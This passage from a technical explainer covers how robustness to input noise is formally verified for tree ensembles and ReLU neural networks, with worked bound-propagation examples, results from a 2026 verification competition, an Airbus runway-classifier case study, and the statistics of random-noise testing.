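The same search works much less well on images. A digit image has 784 pixels, so two trees seldom test the same one. Because boxes that limit different pixels always overlap, the search can discard few combinations as impossible. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to list every region of a digit classifier with trees of depth 10. The search finished for four trees, but they stopped it after 72 hours for five.

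To make the check feasible, they confined the noise to a 5 by 5 pixel window, which they slid across the image one pixel at a time. Each pixel in the window could change by one grey level out of 255. By their count, this cut the number of noisy versions of an image from 2⁷⁸⁴ to about 2³⁴. Certified accuracy was between 75% and 84% for forests and between 61% and 79% for boosted models. One counterexample differed from the original image in a single pixel, by an amount too small to see. Real sensor noise affects the whole image at once, and allowing every pixel to change by one grey level would give the same or lower certified accuracy.

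Here the larger models tended to be more robust. For boosted models of depth 10, robustness rose from 65.8% with 25 trees to 78.8% with 100. The loss of robustness with depth in the collision study is therefore not a general rule.

*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a version of VoTE that combines the two techniques and no longer needs the window. It computes the fast bound on the noise set and stops if the bound is conclusive. Otherwise, it splits the noise set along the boxes of one tree and recomputes the bound on each piece. With noise of one grey level in every pixel, it checked a forest of 25 trees of depth 10 on a whole test set in 21 seconds. Checking a forest of 75 trees of depth 5 took more than two hours and left 84 images unsolved at a limit of 60 seconds each. Running on 32 processor cores cut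 the time to about five minutes, but 11 more images ran out of time.

The 2021 version of VoTE can also check requirements other than robustness. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted models to imitate a prototype that tells aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, and removed every example that broke any of ten written requirements. All the models were more than 95% accurate on held-out data, but VoTE still found violations in seven of its checks.

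### Why some ensembles are hard to check

The explosion in the number of regions reflects the difficulty of the problem itself, not just a weakness of VoTE. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gives an ensemble a positive total. They proved it by turning 3-SAT into trees. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", holds.

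A 3-SAT puzzle with *m* clauses can be written as an ensemble with one tree per clause, where a variable counts as true if its input is above 0.5. Each tree outputs 1 if its clause holds and −*m* if it fails. If all the clauses hold, the total is *m*. If any clause fails, the total is at most (*m* − 1) − *m* = −1. A program that could quickly find an input with a positive total whenever one exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

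Ensembles from ordinary training are often easier to verify than these artificial ones. Kantchelian and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each threshold test becomes a variable that is 1 if the test holds and 0 if it doesn't. For the two small trees, let p₀ stand for x ≤ 0 and p₅ for x ≤ 5. The constraint p₀ ≤ p₅ excludes the impossible case in which x ≤ 0 holds but x ≤ 5 doesn't. The solver looks for the nearest input with a different label. For 4.5, that input lies just above 5, so one run shows that the label is stable for every ε up to 0.5.

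Chen and colleagues explained why the number of inputs matters. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a common region. Finding the feasible combinations therefore means finding groups of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes overlap in every pair. For *K* trees with *n* leaves each and *d* inputs, the work is at most on the order of the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. With 25 trees of 1,024 leaves, nᴷ is about 10⁷⁵. The limit falls to about 10²⁸ with six inputs but stays at 10⁷⁵ with 784. VoTE visited far fewer regions than either limit, but the gap between the limits is consistent with its results on vehicles and digits.

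Their own method is faster but not exact. It merges the trees in small groups, lists the feasible combinations within each group, and adds up the extremes of the groups instead of those of the individual trees. Merging the two small trees replaces the false minimum of 0.25 with the true one, 0.45. On a large physics data set, the method guaranteed an average noise radius of 0.0022 in about 1.3 seconds per input. The exact solver took 68 minutes to find the true average, 0.0028.

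Training can also produce ensembles that are easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) prunes an ordinary ensemble until different trees' thresholds for the same reading lie more than 2ε apart. Noise in that reading can then affect only one tree. The two small trees already meet this condition for ε = 1, because 0 and 5 are more than 2 apart. When trees meet the condition, their lowest scores within a noise set can all occur together, so the fast bound for that set is exact. The pruned ensembles lost a limited amount of accuracy and were usually more robust. The 2023 method applies to trees that vote for a class, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends it to boosted models.

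### Training trees to withstand noise

Training on random noisy copies has had mixed results since the collision study. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared eight ways of training tree ensembles on six data sets and checked the results with an exact solver. Noisy copies raised a forest's certified accuracy from 83% to 88% on a set of radar signals, but lowered it from 70% to 50% on a set of credit records.

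Methods that account for noise when choosing each threshold did better. One of them, Groot, reached 92% on the radar data. On a set of card payments, an ordinary forest had an accuracy of 77% and a certified accuracy of 10%, although ε was only about 0.00015. Groot had the same accuracy and a certified accuracy of 76%. These figures don't show that Groot detects fraud well, because a model that labels every payment legitimate is perfectly robust and its certified accuracy equals its accuracy. Gerlach and colleagues warn that some models gain robustness by mostly predicting the most common class, so it would help to know how much fraud the robust models catch.

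Another option is to train on copies of the training data with deliberately harmful noise added. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) did this with XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program. A search for harmful noise with ε = 0.167 had made the original model's accuracy collapse, and the retrained model kept 32% accuracy. Such a search can miss harmful noise, so 32% is an upper limit on the retrained model's certified accuracy at that radius.

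Much higher figures are possible when the noise set is narrower. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used the exact solver on a forest of 100 trees and a boosted model of 300 trees, both of which detect attacks in network traffic. The noise could roughly double a typical measurement, but it could change only the 42 of 82 measurements that an attacker can influence. Both models provably kept detecting at least 99.8% of the sampled attack records, and the solver left 49 cases undecided across all its runs. Zaro suggests, but did not check, that the trees rely largely on the measurements an attacker cannot change. The collision detectors could not be protected this way, because all six of their readings could drift.

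### Glitches and sensitivity

All these checks count any change of label inside a noise set as a failure, although a classifier with two labels must switch between them somewhere. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) sorted such failures by the labels of nearby training examples. For one boosted model, they found 258 failures around 2,200 test inputs. In 35 cases the nearby examples had both labels, so a change of label was to be expected there. In 137 cases they all had the same label, and in the other 86 there were too few examples to tell.

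They also defined a failure that is harder to excuse, called a glitch, in which the output jumps and then jumps back as one input rises slightly. In their example, a college rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. The two small trees would have a glitch if tree 1 gave A a score of 0.1 for x ≤ 0, because the labels from left to right would then be B, A, B. In a model that predicts breast cancer, Chandra and colleagues found a narrow range in which the predicted risk fell and rose again as a measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

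Finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. The tool Vikriti still handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half, and it found glitches in almost every model tested.

Sensitivity is a related property, defined over the whole input space. An ensemble is sensitive to chosen features, such as a person's age, if changing only those features can change the output by more than a set amount. Earlier tools looked for one pair of inputs that shows such a change. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions that can be paired with another region in this way, where the two may differ in only a limited number of threshold tests. Suppose one test may differ and the score must change by more than 0.25. In the small trees, two of the three regions count, the ones on either side of x = 5, because A's score drops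 from 0.75 to 0.45 there. The third does not count because the step at 0, from 0.55 to 0.75, is too small.

Their program, XCount, estimates the count within a stated margin of error at a stated confidence level. They ran it on 3,194 test problems with 10 to 100 trees. Each region counts once, regardless of its size or how often real inputs fall into it, so a high count doesn't by itself mean that many people would be affected.

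## How can robustness be proved for a neural network?

A verifier can list the boxes of inputs on which a tree ensemble's score is constant, but a neural network usually has no such boxes. Many networks instead consist of linear pieces, and a verifier can easily find the lowest value of a linear function over a box-shaped noise set by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the lower result.

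A network has layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total, z. Albarghouthi describes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as a very popular choice:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. If noise cannot change the sign of the total, the unit is linear throughout the noise set. If the total can fall on either side of zero, the unit is undecided. An exact analysis has to cover both cases, so each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. Ten undecided units can produce up to 1,024 cases and 300 can produce up to about 10⁹⁰, although some combinations may be impossible, as with trees.

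### One small network, three methods

Suppose a classifier takes two readings, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and noise can change each by up to ε = 0.4. Then x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9. The raw scores for classes A and B are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Without noise, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the label is A. The label is stable if A's lead, s = h₁ − h₂, stays positive throughout the noise set. In that set, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 2.3, so h₁ always equals x₁ + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 1.3, so the second unit may be active or inactive.

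The method that needs the least computation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Here h₁ is at least 0.7 and h₂ is at most 1.3, so s is at least 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6, which doesn't settle whether the network is robust. The bound is too low because no input gives both h₁ = 0.7, which requires x₁ = 0.6, and h₂ = 1.3, which requires x₁ = 1.4.

A better method bounds h₂ with a straight line instead of a single number. The line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of its range, 0 at z = −0.3 and 1.3 at z = 1.3. The ReLU never rises above this line in between, so

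h₂ ≤ (1.3 / 1.6) · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) = 0.8125x₁ − 0.8125x₂ + 0.24375

Subtracting this from x₁ + x₂ gives

s ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375

Both inputs now have positive coefficients, so the right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1. Its value there is 0.05, so the label is stable.

Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the exact minimum of s, which is 0.2. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and s = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and s = x₁ + x₂, which is more than 1.2 because both readings are then at least 0.6.

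The same calculations work for other noise radii ε around the same input. The interval bound is 1 − 4ε, and the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. Once ε passes 0.25, the second unit becomes undecided and the linear bound is 1.25 − 3ε.

| Method | Lower bound on s at ε = 0.4 | Proves stability for ε below | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.6 | 0.25 | no |
| Linear bounds | 0.05 | about 0.417 | no |
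| Splitting | 0.2 | 0.5 | yes |

All three methods are sound, at least in exact arithmetic, because their bounds never exceed the true minimum. But at ε = 0.45 the linear bound is −0.1 even though the label is still stable, so a verifier that used only linear bounds would have to return "unknown".

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation applies the interval or linear calculation to a network with many layers. In the interval version, the lower limit of a unit's total is calculated from the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The upper limit is calculated the opposite way. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the intervals allow combinations of values that no real input could produce, and the resulting error builds up from layer to layer.

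The linear version, CROWN, works backwards from s. It replaces each undecided unit in the last hidden layer with a line, using an upper line if the unit lowers s and a lower line if it raises s. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. Terms that contain the same input can cancel, which is how x₁'s coefficient fell to 0.1875 in the example. The lines depend on the range of each unit's total, so CROWN has to bound those totals first.

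Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced linear bounds with intervals for some of the hidden units so that they could divide the calculation between two graphics processors. On digit classifiers with layers of 256 units, this moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. The looser bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by hundreds is useless for comparing scores.

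CROWN has some freedom in choosing the lower line. Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. In the small network this choice affects the upper limit of s:

s ≤ x₁ + x₂ − λ(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2.3 − 0.5λ

With λ = 0 the upper bound is 2.3, and with λ = 1 it is 1.8, which is the true maximum. An extension called α-CROWN improves the slope of every undecided unit by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. The bound is valid at every step, so the program can stop as soon as the proof succeeds.

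A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. A single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs has about 4 gigabytes of weights, and the coefficients of the lines need additional memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried dividing only the stored weights between the two processors. This cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing any of the bounds. When the verifier also splits cases, however, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes, which their method does not divide.

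### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with splitting, as the 2021 version of VoTE does for trees. If the bound for the whole noise set is inconclusive, the verifier picks an undecided unit, creates one subproblem in which the unit's total is positive and one in which it is negative, and computes new bounds for both. It keeps splitting the subproblems whose bounds are still inconclusive. Since the network has finitely many units, each subproblem eventually becomes linear and can be solved exactly, so the method is complete.

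One split is enough to prove robustness at ε = 0.45, where the linear bound failed. If x₁ is at least x₂, s is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is less than x₂, s is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.6. Both bounds are positive, so the label is stable.

The bound of 0.6 uses only the limits on each reading and ignores the fact that x₁ is smaller than x₂ in that subproblem. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses such facts by adding them to the bound with a multiplier β. In this subproblem x₁ − x₂ is negative, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) to s can only lower it. With β = 1, this gives

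s ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≥ 1.1

The better bound is unnecessary for the small network, but it can save many further splits in a large one. α,β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of subproblems at once. Other tools reduce the search differently. NeuralSAT, for example, records impossible combinations of unit states and skips every later subproblem that contains them.

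A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the units. At ε = 0.4, cutting the range of x₁ into five slices of 0.16 raises the interval bound from −0.6 to 0.04 in every slice, which proves the property without any lines. Splitting inputs works well for a network with few inputs, but for an image with 784 pixels, halving each pixel's range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so tools for image classifiers usually split on units.

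Most tools also look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers s fastest and returns it to the noise set whenever it leaves. Any input in the set with a negative s shows that the network is not robust over that set. If the search finds none, a proof is still needed because the search can miss counterexamples.

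### Exact encodings

Another approach is to write the whole network as constraints and give them to a general solver. For a mixed-integer solver, of the kind that also works for tree ensembles, each undecided unit gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1. For the second unit of the small network at ε = 0.4, with z = x₁ − x₂, the constraints are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 1.3a, h₂ ≤ z + 0.3(1 − a)

The constraints force h₂ = z when a = 1 and h₂ = 0 when a = 0. The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear. The highest h₂ that the constraints then allow lies on the line from the worked example, so the solver's first bound is again 0.05. Fixing a at 0 and then at 1 gives the true minimum, 0.2. A mixed-integer solver therefore does its own branch and bound. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for some smaller networks, with limits from α-CROWN in place of −0.3 and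 1.3.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and at first treats z and h₂ as unrelated variables. In a search for a counterexample with s ≤ 0, simplex might find x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.1, z = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.7. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, but ReLU(0.5) is 0.5, not 0.7. Reluplex corrects either z or h₂, then uses simplex to adjust the other variables so that the linear constraints still hold. If it lowers h₂ to 0.5, s rises to 0.2 and the input is no longer a counterexample. If it raises z to 0.7 by moving x₁ to 0.8, h₂ must rise to 0.9 to keep s at 0, so h₂ still does not equal ReLU(z).

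If several repairs of the same unit fail, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Neither case has a solution in this example, so the label is stable. Delaying the split helps in larger networks, where many units may never need one because simplex happens to give them consistent values.

A third family of exact methods computes the set of all outputs the network can produce. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes such sets as "stars", each defined by a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one may move in each direction. The noise set of the small network is a star with centre (1.0, 0.5) and directions (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), with each multiplier between −1 and 1. A linear layer changes only the centre and the directions. An undecided ReLU unit cuts the star in two, so the number of stars can double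 with each such unit.

When this takes too long, NNV3 can instead run the network on sampled inputs and give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. This method scales to much larger networks, but it does not prove that no counterexample exists.

### Why no method is fast on every network

The robustness check would be a linear program, solvable in polynomial time, if the network had no activation functions, but ReLU units make it NP-complete. The Reluplex paper established this, and *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a proof that uses 3-SAT, the logic problem also used to prove that the check is hard for tree ensembles.

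In this proof, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 if any of them is 1. The network adds up the results of all m clauses, so its output is m exactly when every clause holds.

There is one complication that trees do not have. A tree's threshold turns any number into true or false, but a ReLU network also accepts values in between. If a, b and c are all ⅓, the clause gives 1 although no variable is true. The network therefore gets an extra output for each variable:

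ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) − 0.5

This is 0 only if a is 0 or 1. An input for which the sum is m and all the extra outputs are 0 is therefore a solution to the puzzle, and hardness follows as it did for trees. The problem is also in NP, because one linear program can confirm a counterexample if we know which units are on and off.

NP-completeness concerns how solving time grows in the worst case, and puzzles of moderate size can still be manageable. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks made from 3-SAT puzzles with 2 to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them.

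Smooth activation functions raise a more basic difficulty. Bollig considers a specification language that can express robustness and many other properties. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide every statement in the language. For a set of activation functions that includes the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, such an algorithm would also solve a problem about the exponential function that Alfred Tarski posed and Bollig lists as open. Bound propagation still works for these networks, because straight lines can also enclose a smooth curve.

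### What the tools can handle

Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools on the 3,373 tasks in the main track of the 2026 competition. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

Vibecheck came second with 3,108 settled tasks, and PyRAT had the next highest count, 2,679. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck.

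SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the leader's total, but only 544 proofs. Part of the shortfall in proofs has causes other than the lack of splitting, since SuperSimple settled no cases on eight of the 24 benchmarks. Still, linear bounds alone are not enough for many of these tasks.

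The overall counts depend heavily on a single benchmark. Of the 3,373 tasks, 1,080 concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and both leading tools settled all of them. Without these tasks, the share of tasks settled falls to 91% for α,β-CROWN and 88% for Vibecheck. Many other tasks test properties unrelated to noise, such as whether a controller keeps a machine in a safe state or whether predictions for a power grid respect physical limits.

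Verification tools have improved considerably on older problems. One benchmark uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Some of its 186 tasks originally took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per task.

The benchmarks in the table below come closer to noise in images, except for the sentence classifiers.

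| Network | Parameters | Noise set | Tasks | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | box around reworded versions of a sentence | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | every colour value, ε = 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | tiny camera movements | 100 | 99 | 99 |
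| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | every pixel, by 1 to 15 levels | 45 | 36 | 22 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 18 | 16 |

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tools did much better on it, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The kind of calculation matters, as does the number of units that the noise leaves undecided. Another benchmark tests the effect of undecided units directly by rewriting networks into equivalent ones that have more of them. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 tasks in this benchmark, including those with unmodified networks, while SuperSimple settled only 52.

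A transformer also has attention layers, which compare parts of the image with one another. These layers multiply varying quantities together and apply softmax, both of which are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of test images correctly, and the noise is a single grey level. The benchmark's creators removed images whose robustness was easy to prove and images with known counterexamples, so 123 out of 200 isn't the models' certified accuracy. A tool called ACT received credit for all 200, but a mistaken proof would be hard to expose without known counterexamples.

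The noise sets are often narrow in other ways. The camera movements for the indoor objects are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. In a benchmark that Collins Aerospace made from aircraft sensor data, the noise is 5% to 40% but affects only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs. On the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN settled 36 tasks, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any sign robust. Even networks trained to be provable can be difficult. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 tasks from such networks, many of them chosen because they were hard.

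### A runway classifier from Airbus

Verifiers have also been applied outside competitions, whose tasks have to fit a common format and a time limit. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied a verifier to a prototype classifier that Airbus was developing, which could help pilots watch for obstacles while they taxi. Airbus had collected video from 400 flights over two years. The network receives a greyscale picture centred on one object, reduced from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32, and labels the object as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these.

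The network has roughly 8,000 ReLU units and correctly labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%). Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to check whether those 1,145 images kept their labels under three kinds of disturbance. Airbus did not intend to use this network in its products.

The noise set is a box of radius ε. A brightness change adds a number b, of size at most β, to every pixel, and a contrast change follows the formula

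new pixel = μ + c · (old pixel − μ)

where μ = 0.2585 is a fixed grey value and c lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

Marabou requires a separate range for each input, so Elboher and colleagues put an extra layer in front of the network. For brightness, this layer has one input for b and one for each original pixel, and it adds b to every pixel. If the pixels can also vary by ε, a single query covers noise and brightness together. For contrast, the only input is c, and the image becomes part of the layer's weights, so each image needs its own version of the network. This method cannot combine noise with contrast, because the formula would then multiply two unknown numbers and no longer be linear.

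Five noise levels (ε) and six brightness levels (β) gave 30 combinations to check per image. Not all of them had to be run, because the properties are monotonic. If an image keeps its label for some ε and β, it also keeps it for smaller values, and a counterexample found for some ε and β is still a counterexample for larger values.

The search starts with the most noise and the least brightness change. If a query finds a counterexample, the network is also not robust to any larger brightness change at that noise level, so the search moves to less noise. If a query yields a proof, the network is also robust to any smaller noise level at that brightness change, so the search moves to a larger brightness change. The search therefore follows the border between proofs and counterexamples. With m noise levels and m brightness levels, the number of queries grows in proportion to m instead of m²,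 provided that no query times out.

This avoided 59% of the queries, although Marabou still had to run 13,231. For contrast changes, which have only one parameter, a binary search avoided 62%. Each query could take up to 6.25 hours and each image up to 80 hours. The noise and brightness analysis ran out of time on 48 images, so its results cover the other 1,097.

| Disturbance | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Undecided |
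|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 235 (21%) | 325 (30%) | 537 (49%) |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 14 (1%) | 829 (76%) | 254 (23%) |
| Noise, ε = 0.2 | 2 (0.2%) | 1,087 (99%) | 8 (1%) |
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,073 (98%) | 24 (2%) | 0 |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 958 (87%) | 139 (13%) | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 (96%) | 42 (4%) | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 (73%) | 306 (27%) | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 (21%) | 901 (79%) | 3 (0.3%) |

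Combining disturbances reduces the number of images that can be proved stable. Marabou proved 235 images stable with noise of 0.05 alone, but only 100 when brightness could also change by up to 0.3.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring because engineers can partly reduce sensor noise, whereas weather and time of day are unpredictable. The numbers support the ranking, but their charts show only the share of images proved robust, which makes the result for weak noise look more certain than it is. At ε = 0.05, nearly half the images are undecided, so the share that actually keep their label could be from 21% to 70%.

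The comparison also favours brightness and contrast because each is set by a single number, while noise can change each of the 1,024 pixels separately. Ordinary sensor noise would rarely come close to the worst combination of those changes. If the reduction to 32 by 32 pixels averages each block of 49 original pixels, it would also shrink independent sensor noise about sevenfold before the picture reaches the network.

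The brightness results may be too favourable. The formula allows pixel values below 0, which is black, and the study's value for the average pixel is only about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Darkening that pixel by 0.5 gives −0.24, which no camera can produce. In a real picture, most of the scene would turn black and lose its detail, but the formula preserves every difference between neighbouring pixels. A proof at β = 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would cope at dusk.

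## What does testing with random noise show?

At the lowest noise level, Marabou left nearly half of the runway images undecided, even though each query could run for hours. Testing with random noise avoids this problem. The tester repeatedly draws noise from a chosen distribution, adds it to an input, and runs the classifier, then counts how often the label is wrong. This works for any classifier that can be run, whatever its size or structure. But random noise disrupts a classifier much less than worst-case noise does, and the difference grows with the number of values in each input.

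### Why random noise misses nearby errors

For a linear classifier, which has a flat decision boundary, the comparison is exact. Suppose a correctly labelled input lies at distance r from the boundary, and every number in it receives independent normal (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because sideways movement brings the input no closer. However many inputs there are, that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. It causes an error if it exceeds r, so the error rate is

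μ = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Solving for the distance gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies this formula to a classifier that gets 1% of noisy inputs wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. This distance does not depend on d, the number of values in each input, but the typical length of a noise vector is σ√d. With three values, that length is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. A 32 by 32 pixel colour picture has 3,072 values, so the typical length is 5.54. About 99% of random disturbances of roughly that length cause no error, while a disturbance 1/24 as long does if it points towards the nearest error.

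Box-shaped noise sets show the same effect. The runway classifier takes 1,024 pixels. Suppose its boundary were flat and every pixel mattered equally, so that moving any one pixel by ε had an effect of one unit. Worst-case noise moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, for a total effect of 1,024 units. If each pixel instead moves independently by a random amount between −ε and ε, most of the effects cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √1024/√3, or about 18.5 units. The worst case is about 55 standard deviations from the average, so random sampling would practically never produce it. A verifier can find a real counterexample for an image that passes any feasible number of random tests.

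Real decision boundaries are curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the comparison still roughly holds if the curvature is small enough. With high probability, the distance from an input to the boundary in a random direction is on the order of √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of input dimensions. They measure curvature at a point on the boundary by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits on one side of it. A larger ball means lower curvature, and a flat boundary has zero curvature because a ball of any size fits. The larger d is, the flatter the boundary has to be for their proof to apply. They could not measure the curvature of real networks' boundaries directly, so they drew two-dimensional slices through them. The boundaries looked nearly flat in these slices, except where three classes met.

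Noise can also be only partly random. One example is the shortest harmful disturbance that combines only m randomly chosen directions. Its length is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. For photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, √d is about 400, so purely random noise has to be hundreds of times longer than worst-case noise to do harm. If m is just 1% of d, the factor falls to 10, which makes partly random noise far more dangerous than purely random noise. On four image networks, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length for values of m down to 1% of d.

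The factor also depends on the kind of noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the result to noise spread evenly over a box and to correlated Gaussian noise. For noise in a box and a flat boundary at a random angle, the factor is about 0.8√d. If the classifier uses only one input, the factor is 1, because noise in the other inputs has no effect and so can't cancel the noise in that one. The factor can also fall well below √d when correlated noise is concentrated in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive.

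Ford and colleagues tested how closely neural networks follow the linear formula. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error by projected gradient descent. For most images, the error they found was close to the predicted distance of 2.33σ. The formula is less reliable for single images. At σ = 0.08, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

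Training can also make a network depart from the formula. A network trained on worst-case noise departed furthest, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicted. One classifier of handwritten digits became more robust to small worst-case disturbances but did no better in random noise.

If a share μ of an image's noisy copies is misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half lie within 0.23 of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and requires no assumption about the decision boundary, so it holds for trees as well as networks. The result applies to the noisy copies rather than the original image, but in use the classifier receives a noisy copy.

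If a classifier makes errors in random noise, then worst-case errors are close to typical noisy inputs. But passing a random-noise test doesn't rule out nearby errors, because a thin region of errors can lie right next to an image and random noise will almost never land in it. Random noise is still an easy way to expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues used it to test several published methods for resisting adversarial perturbations, all of which other researchers had already shown to fail, and none of the methods improved accuracy in noise.

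### How many clean samples are enough?

Suppose the label fails with probability q each time someone adds noise. The chance that n independent samples all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. So after n samples without a failure, q is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is 6.9/n. If one sample fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The last two columns of the table show how long the samples would take at speeds that Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) report in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They ran a small collision-detection network ten billion times in about three minutes, and a two-million-parameter image network five million times in about an hour.

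| Failure probability to rule out | Clean samples needed (95%) | Small collision network | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | under a second | 2 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | under a second | 36 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1 minute | 25 days |

Small failure probabilities matter because classifiers make many decisions. A classifier that labels 30 images a second and fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per image fails about once every nine hours.

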